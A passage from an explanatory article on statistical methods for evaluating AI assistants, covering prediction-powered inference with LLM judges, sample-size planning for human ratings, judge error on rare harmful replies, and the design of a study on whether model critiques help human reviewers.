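That is 3.1 percentage points, slightly better than the 3.5 from the 200 human labels alone. If people and the simulator agree only 65% of the time, the figure rises to 4.1 points, and the researchers would have done better to ignore the simulator.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the simulator a weight, w:

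$$\text{estimate} = 58\% + w\,(70\% - 69\%)$$

A weight of 1 gives the 59% above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. Researchers can estimate the best weight from the data, and with a large enough sample the result is essentially never less precise than human labels alone.

| Method | Standard error at 80% agreement | Standard error at 65% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
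| Full correction, w = 1 | 3.1 points | 4.1 points |
| Best weight | 2.8 points (w ≈ 0.62) | 3.4 points (w ≈ 0.27) |

With the best weight and 80% agreement, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 304 human labels, so the 10,000 simulated labels replace about 104 human ones. At 65% agreement, they replace only about 14. GPT-4's agreement rate in AlpacaFarm was also about 65%, although it was nearly as good an annotator as a person. A simulator can therefore match a typical annotator and still save very little human work.

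Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* When they used only one language-model judge, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Correcting with human scores raised this to close to 95%. When the set of simulated labels is large, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the judge's correlation with people. In the example above, the correlation is 0.59 at 80% agreement, so the judge would save about 35% of the labels.

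They also found that researchers should usually have both systems respond to the same inputs, because using different inputs nearly always made the comparison less precise. With few human labels, the standard significance test could produce too many false alarms, and a permutation test was more reliable. This test repeatedly flips the sign of randomly chosen differences between the systems to see how large a gap could arise by chance.

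The correction works only if the human-labelled requests are a random sample of the requests the researchers care about. If people judge only the easy requests, the correction will be wrong for the hard ones. If researchers adjust the simulator's instructions on the same 200 requests they use to correct it, the simulator will look more accurate than it is. The method also treats human labels as the truth, so if people choose longer answers regardless of quality, the corrected results will have the same bias.

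The standard errors above also leave out differences between raters. Suppose some people like the new assistant more than others do, so that individual win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the human average is then about 3.7 points if 50 people share the 200 judgments, and about 6.7 points if three people do. Three is the median number of annotators in language-generation papers, so many published results are probably less certain than you would expect from their number of items.

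### How few human labels are enough?

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, provides a way to plan the number of human ratings in advance. Suppose a study would need n ratings if it used only people, and ρ is the correlation between human ratings and those predicted from the model's. However many model ratings the researchers add, they still need at least this many human ones:

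$$n(1 - \rho^2)$$

A study that would need 200 human ratings without a model needs at least 60 with a model whose ρ² is 0.7, and 65 if the model supplies 2,000 ratings. With the simulator that agreed with people 80% of the time, the minimum would be about 130. Researchers need a pilot study to estimate ρ², and if that estimate is too high, the main study will be too small.

A judge may also be reliable on only some parts of a task. Kim cites a study of 21 aspects of empathic communication in which chance-corrected agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. Researchers can collect more human ratings where the model is weak, but in Kim's examples this reduced the number of ratings needed by at most 13% compared with sampling everything at the same rate. A simple random sample is therefore a sensible default.

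Rare failures require an especially accurate judge. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies 5% of the time, and a model judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag nearly three times as many replies as it should:

$$0.05 \times 90\% + 0.95 \times 10\% = 14\%$$

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to estimate how often the judge misses harmful replies and how often it flags harmless ones, then allows for those mistakes when testing whether the failure rate is below a safety limit. But 200 human labels would include only about 10 harmful replies and 190 harmless ones, so both estimates would be uncertain. The paper's variance formula implies a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points for the failure rate, compared with 1.5 for the 200 human labels alone. If the judge caught 99% of harmful replies and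 wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, the standard error would fall to about 0.8 points.

Feng and colleagues accept that prediction-powered inference can detect a safe system more reliably than their own approach. But their approach lets developers learn whether a judge misses harmful replies or raises false alarms, which helps them choose a better judge.

### A minimum design

Suppose the company behind the holiday assistant wants to show that a model's critiques help its reviewers catch bad passport advice. Before collecting data, it should publicly register its main question, sample size, rules for excluding people and method of analysis. Collins explains in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that flexible analysis gave psychologists several chances to find an effect, and that only 36% of psychology papers replicated in one large review. Alignment research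 has the same problem. For example, the accuracy of Ought's method for checking claims about film reviews depended on choices the team made after seeing the data.

The company also needs a baseline in which reviewers judge the same advice without critiques. Random assignment would prevent the more careful reviewers from choosing the critiques. A third group could get placebo critiques that take just as long to read but only restate the advice. If this group improves as much as the one with real critiques, the benefit probably comes from spending more time on the question.

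The study's authors should not be participants, because they know what result they want and understand the method unusually well. Participants should use the critiques for their intended purpose, judging real passport advice in the time reviewers normally have. The proportion of wrong advice should be realistic, since it can change which method looks better, as it did in the COVID-19 experiment.

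The company should state which population its participants represent and how it recruited them. If it tests whether critiques help people from Prolific, the results may not apply to its own reviewers, who may know more about visas or be more tired. A small check on those reviewers would be more useful than adding another thousand online participants.

Detecting a ten-point gain would take about 385 people per group if each reviewer judged one piece of advice. The company can recruit fewer people if each reviewer judges several, but its analysis must then account for the fact that one person's judgments tend to be similar.

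A much smaller study can still expose a large error in a simulation. Suppose simulated users succeed with the assistant 70% of the time, but only 8 of 20 real users do. If the true rate for real users were 70%, a result this low would occur in only about 1 in 200 such studies. The study would therefore show that the company shouldn't rely on the simulation, although with only 20 people, the real success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 22% and 61%.
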